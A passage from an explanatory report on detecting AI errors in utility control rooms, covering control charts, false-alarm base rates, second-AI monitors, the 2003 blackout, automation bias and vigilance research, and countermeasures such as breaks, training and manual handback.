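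A cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, is faster because it adds up small deviations. In this example, engineers subtract 42 hours from each reading and add the result, positive or negative, to a running total that never goes below zero. The chart signals when the total passes 20 hours. A second total does the same for readings below 38. Once the average has moved to 44, the total grows by an average of two hours per reading and reaches 20 after about ten readings.

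The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before each chart signals:

| Shift in the average | Shewhart chart | Cusum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false signal) | 370 | 465 |
| 2 hours | 155 | 38 |
| 4 hours | 44 | 10 |
| 8 hours | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 12 hours | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cusum is much better at detecting small shifts and slightly slower to detect large ones, so engineers often run both charts, although this produces more frequent false signals. After retraining the model, they can also start the running total at half its limit in case the repair failed. This cuts the average wait to detect a four-hour shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, but false signals come every 430 readings instead of every 465.

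Adding rules about patterns, such as a long run of readings on one side of the average, also helps a Shewhart chart detect shifts sooner. According to *Shewhart ARL*, a guide from the statistics software maker SigmaXL, a chart with all eight common rules detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 9.7 readings. But it also gives a false signal about every 88 readings, roughly four times as often as a chart without the added rules. A cusum chart is as fast and gives far fewer false signals.

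These figures assume that each reading is independent of the last. Predictions from consecutive days are usually similar because they use much of the same data, so a utility should test its chart on past records before relying on the figures.

A control chart also detects changes that may not be errors. If the generators are wearing out, the predicted downtime should rise. The chart will never flag an AI that has always predicted ten hours too little downtime. Where the outcome is soon known, as with tomorrow's demand, charting the difference between forecast and outcome works better.

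### Flags, logs and a second AI

Many models can give a confidence level with each output. This helps only if the levels match the results, so that about nine in ten forecasts marked as 90% certain turn out right. The utility can check this against past forecasts, but the levels may be less accurate in new conditions, when the operator most needs them.

An out-of-range flag compares the model's inputs with its training data and doesn't rely on the model's confidence. The simplest version stores the lowest and highest training value of each input and warns when a new value falls outside that range. It misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, full pump power and zero flow are each normal, but both at once may mean a blocked pipe. More elaborate flags measure how far the inputs, taken together, are from anything in the training data.

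A warning is more useful if it comes early. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on an AI assistant for grid operators that raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its possible actions. An operator who learns at two o'clock that the AI may not be able to handle a problem at three has an hour to study it.

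Logs rarely help operators catch an error as it happens, but without them nobody can measure how often the AI is wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise recording inputs, outputs and times, and logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Without that separate identity, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the AI or an operator closed a valve.

Some designs add a second AI to monitor the first. Leyli-abadi and colleagues include continuous monitoring of the AI's behaviour as one of eight functions in their framework for power grids, railways and air traffic. A monitoring AI doesn't have lapses in attention as a person does, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first AI. For example, if both were trained on data from the same ten mild winters, both may fail to detect a bad forecast on a very cold night. A monitor that uses different data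 or sensors, or a physical model, is likely to be more useful than one that runs similar software.

### Why most alarms may be false

Each of these checks can raise false alarms, and when faults are rare, most of the alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose a model examines 10,000 readings, 10 of which show a real fault. If it flags 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy readings, it will raise about 110 alarms, about 100 of them false.

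Real alarms: 10 × 95% = 9.5

False alarms: 9,990 × 1% = 99.9

Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7%

A supplier could truthfully describe a model as 99% accurate even if only about 9% of its alarms were real. An operator who dismissed every alarm from that model would be right more than nine times in ten. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise utilities to compare the expected false positives with the base rate of real events.

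The share of real alarms depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on how many faults the model catches:

| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Model catches every fault | 10 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Model wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Alarm only if two independent detectors agree | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |
| The same, but the detectors share half their false alarms | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |

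Requiring two independent detectors to agree works very well in this example, although the pair misses about one fault in ten, compared with one in twenty for the single model. Most of the benefit disappears if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, which is the practical drawback of using a second AI that resembles the first.

The false alarms also take up the operator's time. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which draws on the alarm-management standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console and rates an average above two as poor. At the target rate, an operator has ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. During upsets, the target is a peak of no more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The system should spend less than 1% of the time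 in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that the standards treat 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can handle over the long term.

If the model in the example takes one reading a minute, 10,000 readings last almost a week, and its 109 alarms amount to about 0.11 every ten minutes. A utility that installs the same model on ten pumps gets 1.1 alarms every ten minutes, which uses up the whole target before any conventional alarms are counted. With 20 pumps, the average passes two and the console counts as poor. The alarms will also tend to cluster, because one hot afternoon can push all 20 models outside their training range at once.

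Many control rooms had little capacity for more alarms even before AI. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals, and only about a third met the guideline of less than one alarm every ten minutes. The figure is old, and the targets suit large process plants, so a small waterworks may need different ones. Still, the IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators with a poor alarm system learn to disbelieve alarms and then to ignore them.

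A utility can avoid many unnecessary alarms by reserving them for problems that require the operator to act. A prediction that a bearing will wear out next month can go on the maintenance team's morning list. Engineers can also run a new model for a few weeks with its alarms off and count how many it would have raised.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation might help an operator judge an AI's alarm or recommendation. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI reached its outputs, but they say it is an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for OT. Explanations help people catch errors only if they make wrong advice less convincing than right advice, and in recent experiments they often haven't.

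In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Since the advice was usually correct, their decisions became more accurate overall, but they got no better at spotting the AI's errors.

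Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these conclusions agreed. Participants who saw agreement still followed the AI more often, and seeing disagreement did not change their decisions. This is a reason to distrust a display in which several parts of one AI confirm each other. Control rooms can still show second readings from separate sensors, because agreement between those is informative. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the AI's separate conclusions only when they conflict, along with what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

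*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice on tutoring, cites earlier research in which people were more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted, but were doubly misled when both were wrong.

The form of the explanation also seems to matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations misled people without AI experience most often, and these people switched to the AI's wrong suggestion in 73.3% of cases. Among people with AI experience, written explanations misled in 36.9% of cases and bar charts in 59.0%. A utility therefore cannot assume that a display that works for its engineers will also work for its operators.

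Explanations that point to evidence look safer than fluent summaries, which earlier fact-checking studies found could lead people to wrong conclusions. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that extracted the relevant evidence and described how it supported a fact-checking verdict. People did not rely on wrong advice more with these explanations than with no explanation. This result does not show that the explanations helped people catch errors, and an AI could still mislead people by choosing which evidence to show.

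Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator. It presents evidence for and against a range of options, whereas most tools give one recommendation to accept or reject. Operators have to compare the options, which gives them more opportunity to use knowledge that the AI lacks.

None of these experiments tested experienced operators at a plant, so their percentages won't carry over to that setting. But Mishra and colleagues also review work suggesting that people's reliance on AI depends more on whether they can verify its claims independently than on whether they get an explanation. Recent AI models also tend to show less of their reasoning, which leaves operators with less to inspect. A utility with a limited budget should probably buy a second sensor before paying for better explanations.

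### When the alarms stopped: the 2003 blackout

Operators also need to know when the monitoring itself has failed. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off an estimated 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). An AI that stops updating could mislead operators much as the conventional software involved in that blackout did.

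At 14:14, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. A programming flaw had made it sensitive to the exact timing of events. The screens did not show the failure, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. The rest of the computer system mostly worked and kept sending accurate data to neighbouring companies, so those companies could see events that FirstEnergy's operators could not.

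At 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP called FirstEnergy about a shared line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of it. When AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the event, an operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. A minute later, AEP dismissed its own equipment's record of the event as a fluke.

Meanwhile, three of FirstEnergy's major lines sagged into trees and disconnected between 15:05 and 15:41, each while carrying less than its emergency rating. Power stations called to report voltage spikes. The operators began to suspect trouble but thought it was on someone else's system. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the alarms had failed, one of them told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. Another major line disconnected just before 16:06, and the failures then spread across the region. Investigators calculated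 that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line disconnected.

The regional coordinator, MISO, also monitored the grid, using software to estimate its state and warn of overloads. But part of the software was not working properly that afternoon, and another part still modeled the first lost line as in service. MISO called FirstEnergy about an overload at 15:36, but by then its own information was incomplete.

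*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and deliberately does not list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. That is reasonable, because several cheap measures might have helped. Alarm software can send a regular test signal, called a heartbeat, to a separate device that sounds an alarm when the signal stops. The control room also had no wall map of the grid, and its operators kept separate handwritten logs, so nobody saw all the clues together.

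For a utility that installs AI, the calls from outside are perhaps the most instructive part, because a neighbour's report serves as a very independent alternative sensor. A procedure could require that when a caller reports an event that the screen doesn't show, the operator treats the screen as suspect until someone has checked it. The base-rate example helps explain why this rule should be written down. In that example, when the model raises no alarm, it is wrong only about once in 20,000 readings, so operators have good reason to trust it until it fails.

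### Grids where only some operators have AI

In 2003, data from FirstEnergy's neighbours could have corrected its picture of the grid. But neighbours can also cause problems that no check inside one control room will explain. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025) describes RAND simulations of this kind of problem, in which a grid's overall performance slipped as the number of AI users grew.

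The model is a game between companies that generate power and companies that supply it to consumers. Each player tries to improve its own payoff, and everyone loses when generation and consumption don't match. At each step, one randomly chosen player can change its output or demand. Players usually choose a good option but occasionally a poor one. A player with AI can consider every option, whereas a player without it considers only options close to its current position.

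The researchers gave AI to between one and twelve players of each type and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps. With few AI users, the grid's total welfare rose towards its maximum and mostly stayed there. With more AI users, it rose faster, but more runs then fell to a much worse state.

RAND's public summary attributes the decline to confusion among operators without AI, but the working paper's explanation rests more on the size of the changes players are allowed to make than on confusion. A player with AI can make a very large change, so its rare poor choices cause large swings that the next player may be unable to offset. Players without AI can make only small mistakes, and they act as a buffer.

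A further test supports that interpretation. When the researchers restricted players with AI to options near their current position but let them keep their other advantages, the runs stabilized. Total welfare was lower than in the best cases with few AI users, but far higher than in the runs that collapsed. Giving AI users only faster decisions, more reliable communications or a better chance of picking the best option did not cause a similar decline.

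The simulations are weak evidence of how often real AI makes poor choices, because the researchers built that tendency into the game. The researchers also could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they started from, and they call their findings suggestive. Still, the result is another reason for a utility to limit how far an AI may move a setting in one step, even when every value in the range is safe for the utility's own equipment.

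Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, or limiting its outputs to non-critical positions. RAND also recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system. An operator who sees a neighbour's power output jump without warning would then at least know whether AI might have caused it, and whom to call.

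## Why people miss the errors of reliable machines, and what helps

A second gauge helps only if the operator looks at it and believes it. Suppose an AI monitors the pumps in a town's water supply and fails to report that one is overheating. The temperature is on the screen, but the operator doesn't catch the problem either. She may have lost concentration after watching for two hours. She may have stopped checking temperatures months ago because the AI had always reported problems. She may have seen the reading but assumed the AI was right. Or she may have gone through the screens as usual, but too quickly, because she almost never finds a problem.

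Psychologists call these the vigilance decrement, automation complacency, automation bias and the low-prevalence effect. They can occur together, and incident reports rarely show which one was involved. They are still worth separating, because a break that restores concentration may not help an operator who trusts the AI too much.

### Losing concentration during a watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he devised the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank white face one step every second, skipping a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Participants watched for up to two hours and only had to report the skips.

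After the first half hour they missed more skips, and their performance stayed low. Shalev calls the decline drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, puts it at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline after that. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, shows results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, after 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, at least half of the loss typically occurs in the first 15 minutes.

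Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of. The 2025 review adds that they may stop paying attention for a while because they look away or daydream. They then make neither correct reports nor false alarms, so their results look much like a mixture of the other two causes. The third explanation is perhaps the most useful for a utility, since it suggests that operators need an interruption more than better eyesight or clearer instructions.

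A control room has more to watch than a single clock face, and the evidence on complex displays is mixed. In one experiment, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. An alarm that sounds until someone acknowledges it avoids much of the problem. The decline therefore matters most for faults that don't trigger an alarm, which include most of an AI's own errors.

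### Checking a machine less because it seems steady

Complacency can appear in people who are busy and alert. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervise automation that monitored four meters. The automation normally corrected any meter that went out of range. When it failed to, the participant had to notice within ten seconds and press a key.

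Sixteen meter faults occurred every ten minutes. For half the participants, the automation caught the same share throughout, either 14 of the 16 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the rest, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The two groups did about equally well for the first ten minutes. After that, participants with varying automation soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with constant automation stayed well below 80% for almost two hours.

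The level of reliability made no significant difference in the constant groups. People who had to step in seven times every ten minutes were about as inattentive as those who had to step in twice. The researchers proposed that people form a view of a machine when they first use it and stop revising that view if the machine keeps behaving the same way.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the effect in 40 participants over four half-hour sessions. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When watching the meters was people's only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore looks more like a decision, often a reasonable one, about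 where to direct limited attention than like laziness.

The result suggests that an AI whose performance varies visibly, such as one that forecasts well in mild weather and badly in storms, may be easier to supervise than one with the same errors spread evenly. However, no utility would buy an AI that became unreliable every ten minutes to keep its operators alert.

### Following a machine against the evidence

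Automation bias concerns how people use evidence as well as how often they look for it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks containing 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka's team told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

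The aid did not flag six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%, while students without an aid missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong recommendations, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people look for them. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

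An operator who follows wrong advice from an AI may not have looked at a gauge that contradicts it, may have looked and decided the gauge was faulty, or may have looked without registering the reading. Moving that gauge next to the AI's recommendation could help in the first case but would do little in the other two.

### Giving up too soon on rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target, much as airport screeners search images of bags. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

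People doing this task had no machine to rely on, and the signals they missed were not brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments come and go, whereas an image in a screening task stays in view until the person moves on. The usual explanation for the misses is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop searching earlier. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, many of these misses occur because the person never looked at the target before answering that it was absent.

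An operator who approves AI recommendations faces a similar task. If the last 300 were all sound, she will probably spend less time on the next one and may skip comparing the valve number with the drawing.

### When a better machine leaves more errors uncaught

As an AI improves, people may catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. The rare-target experiments directly support this. The 1992 experiment does not, because reliability made no difference to the share of failures people caught, but even its more reliable automation failed on one in eight faults. A useful plant AI should fail far less often, which would make its errors rare enough for people to miss a larger share of them.

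A larger share of missed errors can still mean fewer missed errors in total. Let e be the AI's error rate and m the share of its errors that the operator misses:

uncaught errors = e × m

If an upgrade changes these from e₁ and m₁ to e₂ and m₂, the total falls when

m₂ ÷ m₁ < e₁ ÷ e₂

For people to miss fewer errors in total, the share they miss has to grow by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people checking 1,000 pictures would miss 35 targets (7% of 500) if half the pictures contained one, and 3 (30% of 10) if only 1% did. The share missed rose about fourfold, but targets became 50 times rarer.

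When an AI's error rate falls only slightly, a small rise in the share of errors the operator misses can cancel the gain. The table starts from a hypothetical AI that makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and an operator who misses 10% of those errors.

| Change to the AI and the operator | Errors | Share missed | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Errors halve, operator checks as before | 50 | 10% | 5 |
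| Errors halve, share missed doubles | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Errors halve, share missed triples | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Errors fall to a tenth, share missed rises sixfold | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Errors fall to a tenth, operator stops checking | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The last row shows a limit. If operators miss 10% of errors now, an AI that makes fewer than a tenth as many errors must leave fewer uncaught, even if the operators never check it. The greater concern is a modest upgrade that has a reputation for being much better.

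Skitka's experiment allows a similar sum with real people, this time comparing an imperfect aid with no aid at all. The averages she reports give the following split of the 100 events:

| Events | Average errors without the aid | Average errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 16.15 | 4.97 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 0.17 | 6.36 |
| All 100 | 16.32 | 11.33 |

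The aid prevented about eleven errors and caused about six, so people did better with it overall. They would have done better still if they had checked it. But this comparison gives every error equal weight. In a control room, an AI tends to fail in unusual conditions, when a missed error may do far more harm than the routine slips the AI prevents.

A utility can also underestimate uncaught errors if it relies on a catch rate measured with a less reliable AI. Suppose the old AI was wrong in 10% of cases and operators missed a tenth of those errors, leaving errors uncaught in 1% of cases. The new AI is wrong in only 1% of cases. If the safety assessment uses the old catch rate, it predicts uncaught errors in 0.1% of cases. But if operators now miss 40% of the errors, the true figure is 0.4%. That is lower than the old 1% but four times the prediction, and someone may have removed another safeguard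 because of that prediction.

### From students to licensed crews

The automation experiments above mostly used students or other volunteers, who learned the task in minutes and risked nothing by failing. The machines in these experiments also failed far more often than would be acceptable in a plant. Licensed crews have expertise that should help them spot errors, but they see real faults so rarely that they should be more likely to miss one, so the percentages from these experiments don't apply directly to them.

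Professionals show the same tendencies. Trained radiologists and airport security officers miss more targets when targets are rare, as do drivers watching for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) describes simulator studies in which pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert did so when one appeared. He also cites systematic reviews which found that experts are generally less prone to automation bias than novices but still make both kinds of error.

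The evidence from control rooms is more mixed. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's alarm system failed and its operators took the lack of alarms as proof that the grid was healthy, a clear case of automation bias. But Jamieson and Skraaning found that nuclear operators handled a plant failure no worse with higher degrees of automation, although they did not test the operators with a faulty support system.

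Much of the research on AI advice comes from medicine. Stein describes a randomised study across 13 American states in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below its unaided level, and the difference between the two drops could easily be chance. On these figures, bad advice would cancel the benefit of good advice if it made up somewhere between 20% and 28% of cases. A well-tested AI should stay far below that on average, but perhaps not in unusual conditions such as an ice storm.

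The benefit of AI advice is clearer with newer language models. In a simulated chest-pain clinic, advice from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. But in the 2026 used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations did not help people spot the AI's errors. These results suggest that current AI has changed how much people gain from advice more than how well they resist bad advice.

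Stein's own subject is the AI-assisted review of nuclear safety documents, where he says direct evidence is still limited because the practice is so new. Reviewers have months rather than seconds, which protects them from hasty decisions, but he expects habit to be the greater danger because they also have time to get used to an AI that is nearly always right. Similarly, maintenance planners and demand forecasters have time to check the AI's work but may gradually stop doing so.

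Licensed crews will probably miss some of a reliable AI's errors for the same reasons students do. The number depends on the plant, the display and the people, so each utility has to measure it.

### Why warnings and prompts do little

Telling people to be careful is the easiest countermeasure, but it has a poor record. Mackworth warned some participants that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals. The warning did not affect their performance. A telephone message encouraging people to try harder sharply improved performance, but the ringing telephone probably helped more than the words, since the 2025 review reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect while an interruption helped.

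Skitka's second experiment tested reminders with 144 students. Half saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation from the aid, but the prompt made no difference. Instructions that they must check each recommendation did not significantly reduce errors either. This is a problem for utilities, because many organisations would first try adding a line to the procedure or a message on the screen.

Feeling personally responsible may help more. Stein cites experiments in which people who had internalised their accountability made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely complying with a procedure did not protect against them. The title of the 2025 paper *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a similar benefit for rare targets. Managers can encourage such motivation but can't impose it, and an employer could hardly give a licensed crew false feedback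 for long without losing the crew's trust.

### Shorter watches

A break is the best-supported remedy for fading concentration. When Mackworth's participants took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes, their performance recovered fully. Much shorter breaks may also work. The 2025 review describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. The interruptions took up about a tenth of the watch.

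Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour off takes two people for each desk, around the clock. The person off watch can do other work, which still counts as a break from watching. But each change of watch needs a handover, and an operator who has just sat down may not know that a pump has been behaving oddly since midnight. A small waterworks with one operator at night can't rotate people, but the operator could still break up the watch by walking to the pump hall or calling a neighbouring site, as long as an alarm can reach them.

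Breaks probably do little to correct misplaced trust. Participants in the 1992 complacency experiment worked in sessions of only 30 minutes, and those whose automation had constant reliability still caught few of its failures.

### Lighter side duties

The 1993 result suggests a different remedy for complacency. People caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, so a utility could relieve whoever supervises the AI of telephone calls, permits and shift reports. Other staff would need time to do that work.

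Lighter duties also create a risk. Mackworth's participants had a single task too, and they lost concentration within half an hour. The two findings are compatible if watching alone works well for a short time, since the 1993 sessions lasted 30 minutes. Lighter duties therefore make most sense together with shorter watches. A utility that only lightens duties may leave an operator with nothing to do all night but watch a reliable machine, a job Bainbridge called impossible.

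Automation does not free up attention by itself. In Skitka's experiment, students found the tasks just as difficult with the automated aid as without it, and they did no better on the joystick task they performed at the same time. A manager who wants to add duties because the AI has supposedly freed up the operator's time would be wise to check first that it has.

### Handing the task back at intervals

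Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether doing a task for a while makes people better at supervising the automation that does it. Participants supervised an automated engine display during three half-hour sessions while doing two other tasks by hand. All groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then ran the engine task themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again.

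Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants who temporarily took the task back from the automation later caught significantly more failures than those whose automation ran without a pause. The result was similar whether everyone got the task back or only those who had been monitoring poorly. Returning it only to poor monitors means fewer people have to do the task manually, but it requires a way to measure who monitors poorly.

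This is among the more promising results because the benefit outlasted the manual period. However, the experiment followed it for only about 40 minutes, too short a time to show how often an operator on a 12-hour shift would need a turn at manual control. Switching back and forth seems to do no harm in itself. In a separate experiment, the 1992 team alternated automation and manual control every ten minutes and found no lasting loss of performance when people resumed the task.

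The main drawback is that the person may do the task worse than the AI. This hardly matters for a demand forecast, because the operator can make her own once a shift while the schedule continues to use the AI's. If the AI runs the pumps, someone has to choose a quiet period for the operator to take over and keep the conventional limits in place, and the operator will have less time for everything else. These periods of manual work may also help preserve manual skill, but that separate benefit needs its own evidence.

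### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

An operator can also write down her own estimate before opening the AI's forecast. If she expects the town to use 4,200 cubic metres tomorrow and the AI forecasts 3,100, the difference gives her a reason to investigate that she wouldn't have had if she had seen 3,100 first. Stein worries about reviewers who routinely see an AI's output before forming their own view, and recommends structured independent verification.

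The evidence in his paper gives reason for caution about this appealing idea. Across several studies of decision aids for clinicians, people changed a correct initial answer to an incorrect one after seeing the aid's advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Forming a judgment first didn't protect them. The pilots who shut down the engine had also stated their intention beforehand. These studies don't show whether people would have done even worse without committing themselves first, so they show that the method has limits but don't refute it.

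It might work better to prevent the operator from quietly dropping her own answer. The software could compare her figure with the AI's and require a third check, such as a simple physical calculation, whenever they differ by more than a set amount. Over time, a record of these disagreements would also show whether the operator or the AI is right more often, which the utility needs to know.

This practice makes a person do the work twice, so a utility could limit it to the most consequential decisions or to a random sample. When the operator knows less than the AI, her own estimate may only add disagreements that waste time.

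### Showing failures during training

Operators who have seen an AI fail may look for errors differently from those who have only heard that it can. Stein reports that aviation training reduces but does not eliminate automation bias, and that it helps more when crews experience deliberate failures of the automation instead of only being warned about them.

Explaining the problem without such practice helps less, and with fewer kinds of error. In Skitka's second experiment, students who were taught about automation bias and how to guard against it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary instructions. The training had no effect on how many events they missed when the aid stayed silent, probably because silence gave them no recommendation to check.

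Practice with frequent faults may help more when a machine gives no warning. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first trained on a vigilance task with many signals detected more of them later, even after signals had become rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, including slower responses and working in pairs. Detection rose only when they inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

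Those bursts also produced more false alarms. After a simulator session full of AI errors, an operator may see errors that aren't there, and wrongly overriding the AI can also cause harm. Trainers should therefore include cases in which the AI looks wrong but is right. They should also use realistic failures, such as a forecast that drifts slowly or a confident answer based on a dead sensor. Participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues similarly preferred to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses but concentrate on the weaknesses.

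### A second checker

In experiments, having a second person check for errors has often added nothing, even though two people who check independently should catch much more than one. If each misses 30% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 30% × 30% = 9% will get past both.

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. One member of each pair operated the controls, while the other helped monitor and also did multiplication problems. The pairs missed as many events and followed as much wrong advice as the students working alone. Wolfe and colleagues also tried using two searchers, one of several remedies that failed.

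People may put in less effort when they share a task. In an experiment Skitka cites, members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Each group member could assume that someone else was watching. Two people checking the same system also tend to see the same screen and the same confident recommendation, so they are likely to make the same mistake.

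Breast screening is a more favourable comparison because it uses double screening, in which two people examine the same images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases into a screener's work did not improve detection over double screening. This result doesn't apply directly to two people who sit side by side and can see what the other is doing.

A second checker is the most expensive of these countermeasures, since it can double the staff for a task. A utility should first make sure that the two people can disagree. The second could work from raw sensor readings, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first person's verdict, and could sign a separate finding instead of countersigning the first. A second checker is probably worth the money for a valve closure that could burst a water main, but for the pump that fills the tank, a low-level alarm on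 a separate sensor would give more protection for less money.

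## Taking over when the AI fails

Even a well-supervised AI will eventually fail in a way that leaves people to run the process without it. With advisory AI, this can be easy. If a demand forecast disappears, the operator uses yesterday's figure and the pumps keep running. It is harder with active AI, or with conventional software that acts on an AI's output, because the operator has to take over control of the process.

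A takeover has six steps, and most of the work for each has to happen long before the failure.

| Step | What must already exist |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the AI is at fault | Written thresholds for leaving it |
| Put the plant in a safe state | A state that is safe without the AI, and an estimate of how long it stays safe |
| Disconnect the AI | A tested switch that does not depend on the AI or its network |
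| Rebuild a picture of the process | Displays of raw readings, and a record of what the AI changed |
| Run on conventional automation or by hand | Procedures, working manual controls, staff, and a way to reach them |
| Decide when to reconnect | Conditions for returning, and a named person who decides |

The order can vary. If the AI itself is filling the tank towards overflow, disconnecting the AI is the quickest way to make the plant safe.

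### Why people take over slowly

Endsley divides the out-of-the-loop problem into two difficulties: detecting that the system has failed, and understanding what state it is in. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. How much of that understanding people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who reads a recommended route doesn't have to work out where things are, as they would if they planned the route themselves.

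Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, looked at which parts of a job people should keep. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task while the computer took over different parts of it: monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. The automation failed several times during the task. In normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but this also made it harder for them to recover after a failure. Having the computer choose the action lowered their workload and improved their awareness.

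That last result is hard to reconcile with the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and co-authors, in which performance after a failure dropped most sharply once automation began to choose actions. It is therefore still unclear which part of the work best keeps an operator ready. Both results suggest that an operator who neither chooses nor carries out actions will be slow to take over.

### Air France 447: an abrupt handover

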